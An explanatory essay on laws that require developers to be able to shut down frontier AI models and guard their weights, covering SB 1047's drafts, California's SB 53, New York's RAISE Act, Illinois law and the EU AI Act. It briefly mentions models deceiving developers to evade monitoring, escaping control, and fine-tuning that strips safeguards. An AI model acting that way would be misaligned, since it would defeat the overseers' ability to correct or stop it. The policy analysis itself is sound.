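# Duties to shut down powerful AI models and control access to them, and their limits once copies leave the developer's hands

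## Models, copies and the meaning of shutdown

A shutdown duty requires the developer of a powerful AI model to remain able to switch it off. An access-control duty requires the developer to prevent unauthorised people from accessing the model. Since 2024, legislators have written both duties into bills and statutes, mostly for "frontier" models, the most capable at a given time. Both duties depend on the developer having some control over the model, which it often does. But a model is essentially a file, and anyone who can read the file can copy it. The developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machine or control who uses it.

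### Why some people want the duty and others distrust it

*The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill text from Rep. Trahan's office in the US House of Representatives, brings together the fears behind these duties. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes theft of a model, catastrophic harm, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring.

Catastrophic harm would most likely come through misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The experts were less worried about loss of control. They judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though the systems were improving in relevant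 areas. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported that by July 2026 lawmakers were citing a breach of Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, in which OpenAI models were involved.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two reasons why even proper testing before release will not be enough. Some dangers appear only after release, when malicious users and other software interact with the model. Users also keep improving a model after its release, for instance by connecting it to tools or adding software that lets it work through long tasks alone, so the model in use next year may be more capable than the one the developer tested.

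Critics worry about who can shut down AI models and on what grounds. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) discusses the US government order that led Anthropic to withdraw its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026. Rozenshtein finds the legal authority for the order plausible but objects that it rested on contested facts and no stated standard, and calls on Congress to define a process. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) complains that shutdown proposals leave unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what would be turned off and when that would be justified.

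Shutting down a model also takes a service away from its users. O'Brien and colleagues recalled two early withdrawals, of Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and of Meta's science model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it. But withdrawing a model that runs inside other companies' products breaks those products, and O'Brien and colleagues thought this could lead to deaths in some industries. They proposed fallback systems and lists of safety-critical customers who keep access when everyone else loses it. Those measures reduce the problem but don't remove it, since an emergency grave enough to justify a full shutdown may also rule out exceptions.

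### Weights, copies and running instances

The models discussed here are neural networks, mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a computer feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, and the final weights are stored in a file. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

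Using the finished model is called inference. The chips combine a question with the weights in a long calculation to produce an answer. This does not change the weights.

Here, a *copy* means one stored set of weights, wherever it is kept. A *running instance* is a copy that has been loaded onto chips and answers requests. A stored copy does nothing until someone runs it, but it can supply any number of instances because each machine reads the same file. For example, anyone may download *Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Downloading the files gives the user a copy. The download page also provides a one-line command that starts a server on the user's own machine, and once the server is running, the user has an instance.

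How big is a copy? Take a model with one trillion parameters and store each as one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

Kimi K2 has one trillion parameters, which Moonshot AI stores in an 8-bit format, at about one byte each, so the model takes up about one terabyte. In March 2026 the drive maker Seagate (2026) announced single hard drives of up to 44 terabytes, so one drive could hold more than forty models of this size. Quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely, can shrink the file further. At half a byte per parameter, the model would take up 500 gigabytes.

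So a copy is easy to keep. Because it is also complete in itself, the copy on the drive will run next year as it does today, even if the developer deletes the original.

Running a model takes much more hardware than storing it. In July 2026 Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fill 2.8 terabytes, a small part of one large drive. Yet *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) cited a Reuters report that most users were unlikely to run the model themselves because the hardware costs so much. This gives governments some control over copies that the developer cannot reach. NTIA, the telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, observed in its 2024 report on published weights that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which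 affects whether a legal demand to take a model down will work. A court can find the owner of a data centre but may be unable to find the owner of a hard drive that holds a copy.

Whoever holds a copy can also change it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on extra data, such as medical notes or text in a neglected language, and it usually costs far less than the original training. People can also change a model without new data, by cutting out parameters or merging several models into one. A model produced in any of these ways is called a *derivative*. Some derivatives are made dangerous on purpose, because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal to help with harmful requests. Others become less safe by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, pointed to findings that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken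 a model's safeguards.

Laws differ in which derivatives of a model they cover. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, counted any copy or modified version of a covered model as a derivative, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", does not fit easily into such a definition. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities without copying the teacher's weights, and it still works if the teacher is shut down.

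### Four acts that people call shutdown

The word "shutdown" covers four different acts, and a developer can perform any one of them without the other three.

| Act | What ends | What can continue | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending user access | Outside customers' use of the model | The developer's own use, and training | Reopen the service |
| Stopping inference | Every running instance the order covers, including the developer's own | Storage of the weights | Load the weights onto chips again |
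| Halting training | Further change to the weights | Instances of versions already finished | Resume from the last saved state, if there is one |
| Deleting weights | Any future use of the deleted copy | Every other copy | Restore from another copy; if none exists, train a new model |

Ending user access is the mildest of the four and the easiest to mistake for the rest. Customers lose the model, but the developer's staff may still be running it. Ending user access is therefore a poor remedy for fears about the model's own conduct, since the threat might come from an instance running inside the company with access to its systems. The June 2026 order concerned access, directing Anthropic to suspend use of the two models by foreign nationals, including those on its own staff.

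The table includes training because a model often runs while it is being trained. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, the model produces answers or carries out tasks, and the training program rewards good results. An order that closed the public service but let this training continue would leave instances of the model running.

Deletion is the only one of the four that a developer may be unable to reverse, and only if no other copy survives. Training again would be very expensive and would produce a similar model rather than the same one. In an emergency, deleting the stored file may not stop the model, because an instance that has already loaded the weights into its chips' memory can keep answering. The developer therefore has to stop the instances first.

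Proposals differ on which acts count as shutdown. "Full shutdown" in SB 1047 covered both training and operation. O'Brien and colleagues wrote about models already in use, so their list leaves out training. It separates removing a model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, and "decommissioning", which can extend to physically destroying the equipment. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would require companies to be able to stop a model, end user access and suspend accounts, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office. Companies would also have to preserve the model's weights, rather than delete them, so that investigators could find out what happened.

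A developer can also take measures milder than shutdown, such as capping the number of requests per hour, blocking particular users, filtering the model's answers or turning off its web browsing. O'Brien and colleagues favoured a graded set of tools partly because a company that can only turn a model on or off will hesitate to turn it off.

### Access to the service and access to the weights

"Access control" is also ambiguous. One kind governs who may use the service. Most people reach a leading model through a website or an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. They send and receive text, while the weights stay on the server. The developer controls this access with accounts, keys, identity checks and lists of blocked users, and can grant or withdraw it for any customer at any time.

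The other kind of access control governs who may reach the file containing the model's weights. It applies to a much smaller group, mainly the developer's engineers and the staff of any partner that hosts the model, and it works through permissions, encryption and physical security. If the wrong person gets an account, the developer can close it but cannot take back answers already given. Closing an account does not stop someone who has obtained the weights from running their own copy.

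Restricting a model's weights is different from restricting access to the service that runs it. On Rozenshtein's account of export-control law, a legal control on weights alone would not affect an ordinary foreign customer of Anthropic, because the weights never leave the company's servers. It would affect the company's own foreign researchers, including some of those it might need to repair the model. Kimi K3 is a converse case. Leung reported that within 48 hours demand had strained Moonshot AI's computers so badly that the company stopped taking new subscribers, while anyone could still download the weights for free.

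Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API. The customer supplies the data, and the developer trains and stores the derivative on its own machines. The developer can therefore withdraw the derivative as easily as it can close an account, which is not true of one that a customer makes on their own hardware.

### Five situations of a copy

Who can stop a model depends on where each copy is. Control of a copy here means the practical power to stop, change or delete it. A contract or licence may give the developer a right to demand that whoever holds a copy do these things, but the effect of that right depends on the holder's willingness to comply or a court's ability to compel them.

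1. The developer runs the copy. Its engineers can stop it without asking anyone: they can revoke keys, end the server processes or, at worst, cut the power. They can also repair a fault for every user at once. Shutdown duties fit this situation best.

2. A cloud partner runs the copy. The machines belong to another company, whose staff can stop any instance on them. The developer can do so too if the partner has given it working controls; otherwise it has to ask, and rely on the contract. O'Brien and colleagues urged developers to take particular care where partners have access to the weights, and to see that cloud companies adopt the same emergency procedures in advance.

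3. A customer holds the copy on a closed network, one with no connection to the outside world. The customer's administrators can stop it. The developer can refuse updates, withdraw support, end the licence and sue, and the instance will keep running through all of that unless the developer built some technical limit into the copy before handing it over.

4. Someone has stolen or leaked the copy. Whoever holds it can stop it, and the developer may not know who that is. It can ask websites to remove the file and courts to order its return, and police can seize a machine once they have found it. The thief, meanwhile, has none of the commercial or reputational reasons for caution that a company has.

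5. The developer has published the copy. Everyone who downloads the weights controls their own copy and can stop only that one. The developer can close its own service and take the file off the site where it posted it. Hosting sites can remove the model as well, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers; determined ones can find the file elsewhere. Some releases leave no central site to ask. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, and NTIA noted that its design keeps any one party from controlling distribution.

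A single model can be in several of these situations at once. Moonshot AI sells access to Kimi K2 on its own platform and also gives the weights away, so if it closed the platform, other people's instances would keep running. A developer can release the weights of a model it has kept to itself, but, as Tse and colleagues put it, nobody can close a model retroactively once its weights are out. For that reason, O'Brien and colleagues limited their scheme to models whose developers still control access, and called the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for other models.

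## California's SB 1047 and copies controlled by the developer

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Its drafts are still useful because they show legislators working out, version by version, which copies of a model they could fairly expect a developer to shut down.

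The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which until 2027 meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Sufficiently large and expensive fine-tuning of a covered model could also produce a new covered model. A June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024), put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time, so the duties were meant for future models.

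### What the final text required

Section 22602(k) defined "full shutdown" as the "cessation of operation" of all of the following:

- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model controlled by a developer;
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

A developer that closed the public service but kept using the model internally would not have met this definition. The definition did not require the developer to delete the weights.

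Before starting to train the model, the developer had to be able to do all this "promptly". A switch built after training would be no use against a model that became dangerous during training. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, objected in a letter to Wiener that nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered, so developers would have to build a switch for every model. This objection is not very convincing, because the threshold depended on computing power and its market price at the start of training, and a company about to spend $100 million on computing has usually budgeted for both.

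The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, much as they exploit backdoors in encryption. That would be a serious problem for a switch hidden inside the model. But the bill let developers choose their own method, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. The Assembly Committee explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs the model. For a hosted model, the switch might be little more than the administrator's existing power to stop the servers. An attacker who gained that power could cause an outage, as with any online service.

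The bill left the decision to carry out a full shutdown largely to the developer. It required each developer to write a safety and security protocol describing in detail the conditions under which it would do so. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request. It also had to implement the protocol as written, so ignoring a condition it had named would have broken the law. However, the bill set no minimum list of conditions, and a cautious lawyer might have advised naming very few. At the start of August, the text still expressly allowed a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model. The final version kept only the general power to grant "injunctive relief", meaning an order to do something or stop doing it.

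During a shutdown, the developer had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as systems whose failure would badly damage public health or safety in the state. The June text had no such clause. The clause addresses, but does not resolve, the problem O'Brien and colleagues raised about withdrawing models that other businesses depend on. It refers to the risk from shutting down "particular" derivatives, which suggests that a developer would assess each version separately. But a full shutdown by definition covers every derivative the developer controls, so a developer that kept one version running for a power company would not have completed one. Presumably it could have stopped that version last, after arranging a replacement.

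Section 22603(a)(1) required the developer, before training, to put in place reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to suit the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, well-funded attackers). The duty covered the model and every derivative the developer controlled.

### How the drafts narrowed the duty

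The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as the bill was called when Wiener introduced it, defined a full shutdown much more widely. The shutdown had to stop the model and every copy and derivative of it, wherever "a person" had custody, control or possession of the machine that held it, but the text did not specify which person. A derivative was any copy, modified or not, and any combination of the model with other software. Read literally, the text required the developer to be able to stop copies on other people's computers.

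The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* pointed out that people had already downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than a million times and uploaded over 600 derivatives of it to Hugging Face. The group, whose members build and use open models, wanted lawmakers to work out how to shut down a model already copied this widely before requiring developers to do it. It also asked them to limit the duties to cases where the developer controls the model. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that opponents feared companies like Meta would otherwise stop publishing their models, leaving nothing for startups that could not afford to train their own.

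Wiener answered in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (May 2024) that the duty applied only while a model remained in the developer's possession and ended once the developer had open-sourced it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, agreed in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this had always been the intent. That may well be true, but the February wording contained no such limit.

The June 5 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) replaced "a person" with the original model's developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models obtained under a licence that the licensor does not grant "on a discretionary basis" or negotiate separately. This indirectly described the standard public licence that comes with published weights, and MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* interpreted the exclusion as a response to the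 open-source complaint. The California Chamber of Commerce, which the Assembly Committee quoted, found the exclusion needlessly hard to interpret and still insufficient.

Later in June the committee dropped the licence exception and the phrase about custody. The new text listed the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch". It also closed a loophole. The earlier text exempted derivatives from most of the bill and counted unmodified copies as derivatives, so a developer could have copied its model to different machines and claimed that the copy was exempt.

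Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), dated July 1, called the new limit "crystal clear", but it was still somewhat ambiguous. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the words about control were attached only to derivatives, so the duty still applied to every covered model, whoever controlled it. A downloaded copy could count as a derivative, because the definition included unmodified copies, but it could equally count as a covered model. Before the bill passed, the legislature removed the ambiguity by adding "controlled by a developer" to the second item, on covered models, as well. Only the item on training still had no such limit, and a developer normally controls its own training. The sponsors' *Section-By-Section Summary* accordingly states that copies of released weights used by other people are not controlled by the developer and fall outside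 the duty.

### What "controlled" could mean

The final text did not define "controlled". It could mean only the practical power to stop a copy, or it could also include a contractual right to have someone else stop it. The bill's history supports the practical meaning: Wiener's letters use "control" and "possession" almost interchangeably, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the duty as covering models that firms "directly control". The difference matters a great deal for some copies, but no court ever had to decide between the two meanings.

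Weights on rented cloud servers are the easiest case. The February and June 5 drafts included computers "remotely provided by agreement". The final text dropped the phrase, but a developer that rents machines can usually still log in and stop its model, and a contrary reading would have let a developer escape the duty by renting its servers. It is less certain whether a developer controls a copy that a cloud company holds and sells access to directly. If the developer can cut off that service itself, it controls the copy. If it can only ask the cloud company to do so under their contract, the answer depends on which of the two meanings of control applies.

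If a customer fine-tunes the model through the developer's API and the developer keeps the result on its own servers, the developer controls that copy. Whether the copy would have counted as a "covered model derivative" depends on how much the fine-tuning cost. A customer who paid for enough fine-tuning to create a new covered model would have become a developer under the bill, and would have needed the ability to stop the model before fine-tuning began. Because the servers belonged to the original developer, the customer would have had to obtain that ability from it.

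It is harder to say whether the shutdown duty covered a licensed copy in a customer's building. The developer may have a contractual right to end the licence, but it cannot reach the machine. The copy is therefore outside the duty if control means practical control, but may be inside it if control means contractual control. The exception in the June 5 draft covered only standard licences, which implied that a separately negotiated licence might not free the developer, but that implication was lost when the exception was removed. To be safe, a developer could have built in a way to stop the copy remotely, though the bill did not clearly require this. If the customer were a federal agency, the bill's duties would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with the agency's contract.

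A developer does not control a stolen copy, even though it still owns whatever legal rights it had in the weights, so SB 1047 gave it no duty to shut that copy down. The bill did require the developer to take reasonable precautions against theft and, if a theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, to report it to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.

The same goes for a published copy that someone else has downloaded, though in that case the developer gave up control on purpose. A developer that published its weights would still have had to be able to shut down its own copies, including any it used to sell access to the model.

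### The $10 million floor for fine-tuned copies

The bill's fine-tuning rules appear to have contained a mistake. In the June committee version, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations created a new covered model, and fine-tuning it with fewer created a derivative, so the two rules together covered every fine-tuned copy.

In August Wiener amended the bill again, after what Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, called productive conversations with industry, academic and open-source groups. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, explained that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would not count as a developer, and that responsibility would rest on the original model instead. This protected small companies that adapt large models. But the final text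 put the $10 million floor into both definitions, with this result until 2027:

| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Status of the resulting copy |
|---|---|
| At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing over $10 million | New covered model |
| Less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing over $10 million | Covered model derivative |
| Any amount costing $10 million or less | In neither fine-tuning category |

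So a copy fine-tuned at low cost falls outside the fine-tuning clause of the definition of a derivative. The other clauses don't obviously include it either, since they cover unmodified copies, copies with changes "unrelated to fine-tuning", and copies combined with other software.

The gap is large. Suppose computing costs $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, the price at which the bill's two main thresholds coincide. Then:

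$10 million ÷ $100 million × 10²⁶ operations = 10²⁵ operations

At that price, only fine-tuning that used between 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced a derivative under this clause. Useful fine-tuning can be far smaller. The Assembly Committee cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). GPT-4's original training reportedly used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many, though that figure was leaked and may be unreliable. If the original training cost $100 million and cost rose in proportion to tokens, fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens would cost less than two dollars.

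A court might still have included these copies. A fine-tuned copy retains the effects of its original training, so it arguably remains a model "trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations and is therefore a covered model in its own right. But that reading would make the separate rules on fine-tuning largely pointless, a result courts generally try to avoid. Alternatively, a fine-tuned copy running inside an app is arguably a copy "combined with other software". This argument seems better, though it would make a copy's status depend on whether someone had connected it to other software.

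The sponsors do not seem to have intended this gap, since the definition of a derivative in their *Section-By-Section Summary* has no minimum cost. But under the bill's literal text, a developer could have fine-tuned its own model for a few thousand dollars, run the new version on its own servers, and argued that the shutdown duty did not apply. This gap is very similar to the copying loophole that the committee had closed in June.

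### The duty on computing clusters

Besides developers, SB 1047 covered anyone operating a large computing cluster (section 22604). The bill defined such a cluster as a set of machines that are joined by a fast data-centre network, can be used to train AI, and can in theory perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

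When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to follow written procedures for identifying the customer, recording how it paid, and assessing whether it intended to train such a model. The operator had to keep records for seven years and be able to promptly shut down any resources being used to "train or operate models under the customer's control".

This would have provided a second way to shut down a model on rented machines, since the cloud company could have stopped it if the developer refused to act or had lost control of its own account. The clause might even have helped with copies that the developer could not reach. If someone had stolen a model and rented a very large cluster to train it further, the cluster's operator could have turned off the machines.

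The duty to make these checks began only when a customer used resources "sufficient to train a covered model". Answering questions with a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so most people running a stolen or published copy would not have needed that much. A thief could have rented a modest number of machines without triggering the checks. A company running a licensed copy in its own building would also have been outside the clause, because it was not a cloud customer.

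An earlier draft tied the operator's switch to "an emergency", but the final version dropped those words and did not specify when the operator should use the switch. The penalties for operators were not heavy by the standards of the industry. They were up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for later ones, with a $10 million limit on the total for related violations.

### Liability for copies outside the shutdown duty

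Limiting the shutdown duty to copies "controlled by a developer" resolved the open-source objection to that duty, but did much less to ease the fear of lawsuits. A developer with no duty to shut down a published copy could still have been liable for what someone did with it.

SB 1047 regulated the act of publishing a model's weights. Before releasing a covered model, the developer had to take reasonable care to build in appropriate safeguards and assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Section 22603(c) prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm. None of these provisions was limited to copies that the developer would control after release.

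Suppose a company publishes a model after testing it poorly, and criminals download it, remove its safeguards and use it in an attack that shuts down a power grid. The company cannot shut down their copy, and SB 1047 would not have required it to. But the Attorney General could have sued over the decision to publish, arguing that a careful developer would have foreseen the danger. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the civil penalty could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages. The developer could not have shifted this liability to users through its licence terms.

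The gap for cheap fine-tuning matters less here because "critical harm" included harm that a covered model "materially enabled", and the criminals could not have made their altered copy without the original. The developer would have had other defences. The bill excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled, and the *Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attackers could have done the same thing anyway. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

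The Chamber of Commerce thought that when someone changed a model and caused harm, liability should fall on the user who intended the harm rather than on the developer. Wiener replied, in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that people could already sue AI developers under ordinary negligence law, and that SB 1047 was narrower because only the Attorney General could bring a case. His reply is a good answer to the claim that the bill invented liability for developers, but a weaker one to open-source developers, who would have had a new statutory duty to predict what strangers might do to their models.

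Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for its model until someone had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power used in the original training. The Assembly Committee supported the bill but wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across so much alteration. The August amendments made the duty easier to meet by lowering the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", but a developer unable to recall a model still had to get the decision right before release.

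### The veto and the replies to it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill chose models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, without considering whether it was deployed in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. Finally, he wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He did not object to the shutdown duty or discuss published weights.

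Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might need to act alone if Congress did nothing.

In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", given the researchers who had helped write it, and complained that the governor's office had not offered these criticisms while there was still time to amend it. He added that without the bill, the companies had only voluntary commitments, which nobody could enforce. Calvin, speaking for one of the sponsors, called the veto a gamble because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Wiener also told KQED, a public broadcaster, that people were already trying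 to cause the kinds of harm the bill addressed.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the idea of regulating uses instead of models. He argued that if developers may build a dangerous system without precautions, rules about its use come too late because they can't be enforced on users. This argument is strong for published weights, since the state may not know who has a copy. But Mowshowitz passed over one advantage of Newsom's approach. A rule about use can apply to a hospital or bank that runs its own copy and can turn it off, whereas SB 1047's shutdown duty reached only developers and the operators of large clusters.

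The point about smaller models also has some merit. Starting in 2027, the bill would have let a state agency revise the computing threshold, but not the $100 million minimum cost. The Assembly Committee had recognised in June that if training became cheaper, dangerous models could fall below that minimum and the legislature would have to change the law. Supporters could fairly answer that the legislature should add smaller models later and still impose a shutdown duty for the largest ones in the meantime.

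After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to study frontier models, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, and Wiener later wrote a new bill, SB 53.

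## Laws in force in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 without the shutdown duty in the earlier bill SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which followed, also lack one. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, concluded that the "kill switch" had lost support after SB 1047, but that nearly all nine required developers to protect their models from unauthorised access. The EU AI Act requires a "stop" button or something similar only for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, and that duty does not yet apply. The Act has no equivalent for the underlying models.

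The laws deal mainly with how a developer protects its model weights and whom it must tell if it loses control of them. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's law since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer. Unlike SB 1047, the laws set no minimum training cost. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The heavier duties apply only to large developers.

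### The shutdown disclosure that California dropped

For part of 2025, SB 53 was set to include a much milder rule about shutdown. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, set out amendments that Wiener had accepted. One would have required each large developer to disclose whether it could promptly shut down copies of models that it "owned and controlled", so a developer without that ability could have complied by saying so.

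As in SB 1047, the word "controlled" excluded copies of open-weight models that other people had downloaded. The word "owned" narrowed the rule further, because a company running someone else's published model on its own servers would have had nothing to disclose, even though it controls that copy completely.

By September the legislature had removed the amendment, and the bill's list of required disclosures had no item on shutdown. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, has none either. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated September 11, says the legislature narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, partly by "simplifying disclosure requirements", but does not explain this deletion. The burden on developers can hardly have been the reason, since the disclosure might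 have taken one sentence. The state would have learned which companies had prepared for an emergency, and a company that falsely claimed to have a switch would have risked a penalty.

The remaining duty is to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how the developer manages catastrophic risks. It must cover ten topics, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A developer may describe its shutdown procedure under that topic, but does not have to.

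If a large developer's framework includes a promise to shut down a model, the developer must by law keep it, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For example, a company whose framework commits it to stop serving a model that helps users build biological weapons would break the law if it discovered such a case and kept the model running. A company may change its framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This arrangement has the same weakness as the safety protocols in SB 1047, because a company can reduce its exposure to penalties by promising less.

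New York and Illinois copied this arrangement, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both also bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its owners and three contacts. The specific penalty for doing so is $1,000 a day, which is unlikely to make a company with revenues of more than $1 million a day shut down a model, so the list of contacts may be more useful in an emergency.

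### Weights that the developer still holds

In California, the framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", which includes employees as well as hackers. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can in principle describe weak protections and comply by following them.

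"Unreleased" has no definition. A model sold through an API has been released in the ordinary sense, but its weights have not. Because the word describes the weights rather than the model, the better reading is that the duty covers hosted models, which are also the ones most worth stealing. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the duty no longer serves a purpose for that model because the weights are no longer secret.

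New York's text (New York State Senate, 2026) is slightly stricter than California's. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California's requires them to describe how they "approach" it. Illinois uses California's wording, but its framework duty begins on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

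All three states let developers redact the published framework to protect their cybersecurity. This is sensible because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief, but it also means the public cannot tell whether the defences are any good. Illinois addresses this problem best. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, who can read the unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the framework rules. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement in the same round of changes that removed the shutdown disclosure.

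A company with revenue below $500 million that trains a frontier model needs no framework in any of the three states, so these laws don't require it to secure the model's weights. Few companies of that size can afford to train a frontier model, but a well-funded startup might, and its weights would be just as dangerous if stolen as those of a larger company.

### When a state must hear about a theft

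Each of the three laws requires frontier developers, large or not, to report a "critical safety incident". The definition includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out of the developer's systems), but only if the incident "results in death or bodily injury", so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone does not count.

Earlier versions were much broader. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered any unauthorised access to the weights, whether or not harm followed. New York's original RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate published it, covered theft, unauthorised access, accidental release and "escape" of the weights if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the replacement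 on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, noted that the replacement aligned some key definitions with California's.

California had reason to narrow its July draft. Read literally, it would have made a company report an engineer who opened a weights file without permission and closed it again. New York's original test would have excluded such trivial incidents while still covering a serious theft. Companies could have complained that an "increased risk" is hard to judge within days, and some would have reported too much to be safe. Those drawbacks seem small compared with those of the alternative the states chose, because a thief can make any number of copies before anyone is hurt, and police have the best chance of finding them all in the period before the first injury.

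The faster deadline for emergencies leaves the same gap. All three laws give a developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, once it learns that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. If a company learns that a thief is planning an attack with its stolen model, then read literally, the laws do not yet require an alert, because a theft that has injured nobody is not a critical safety incident. A court might resist such a perverse result, though the definition leaves it little room to do so.

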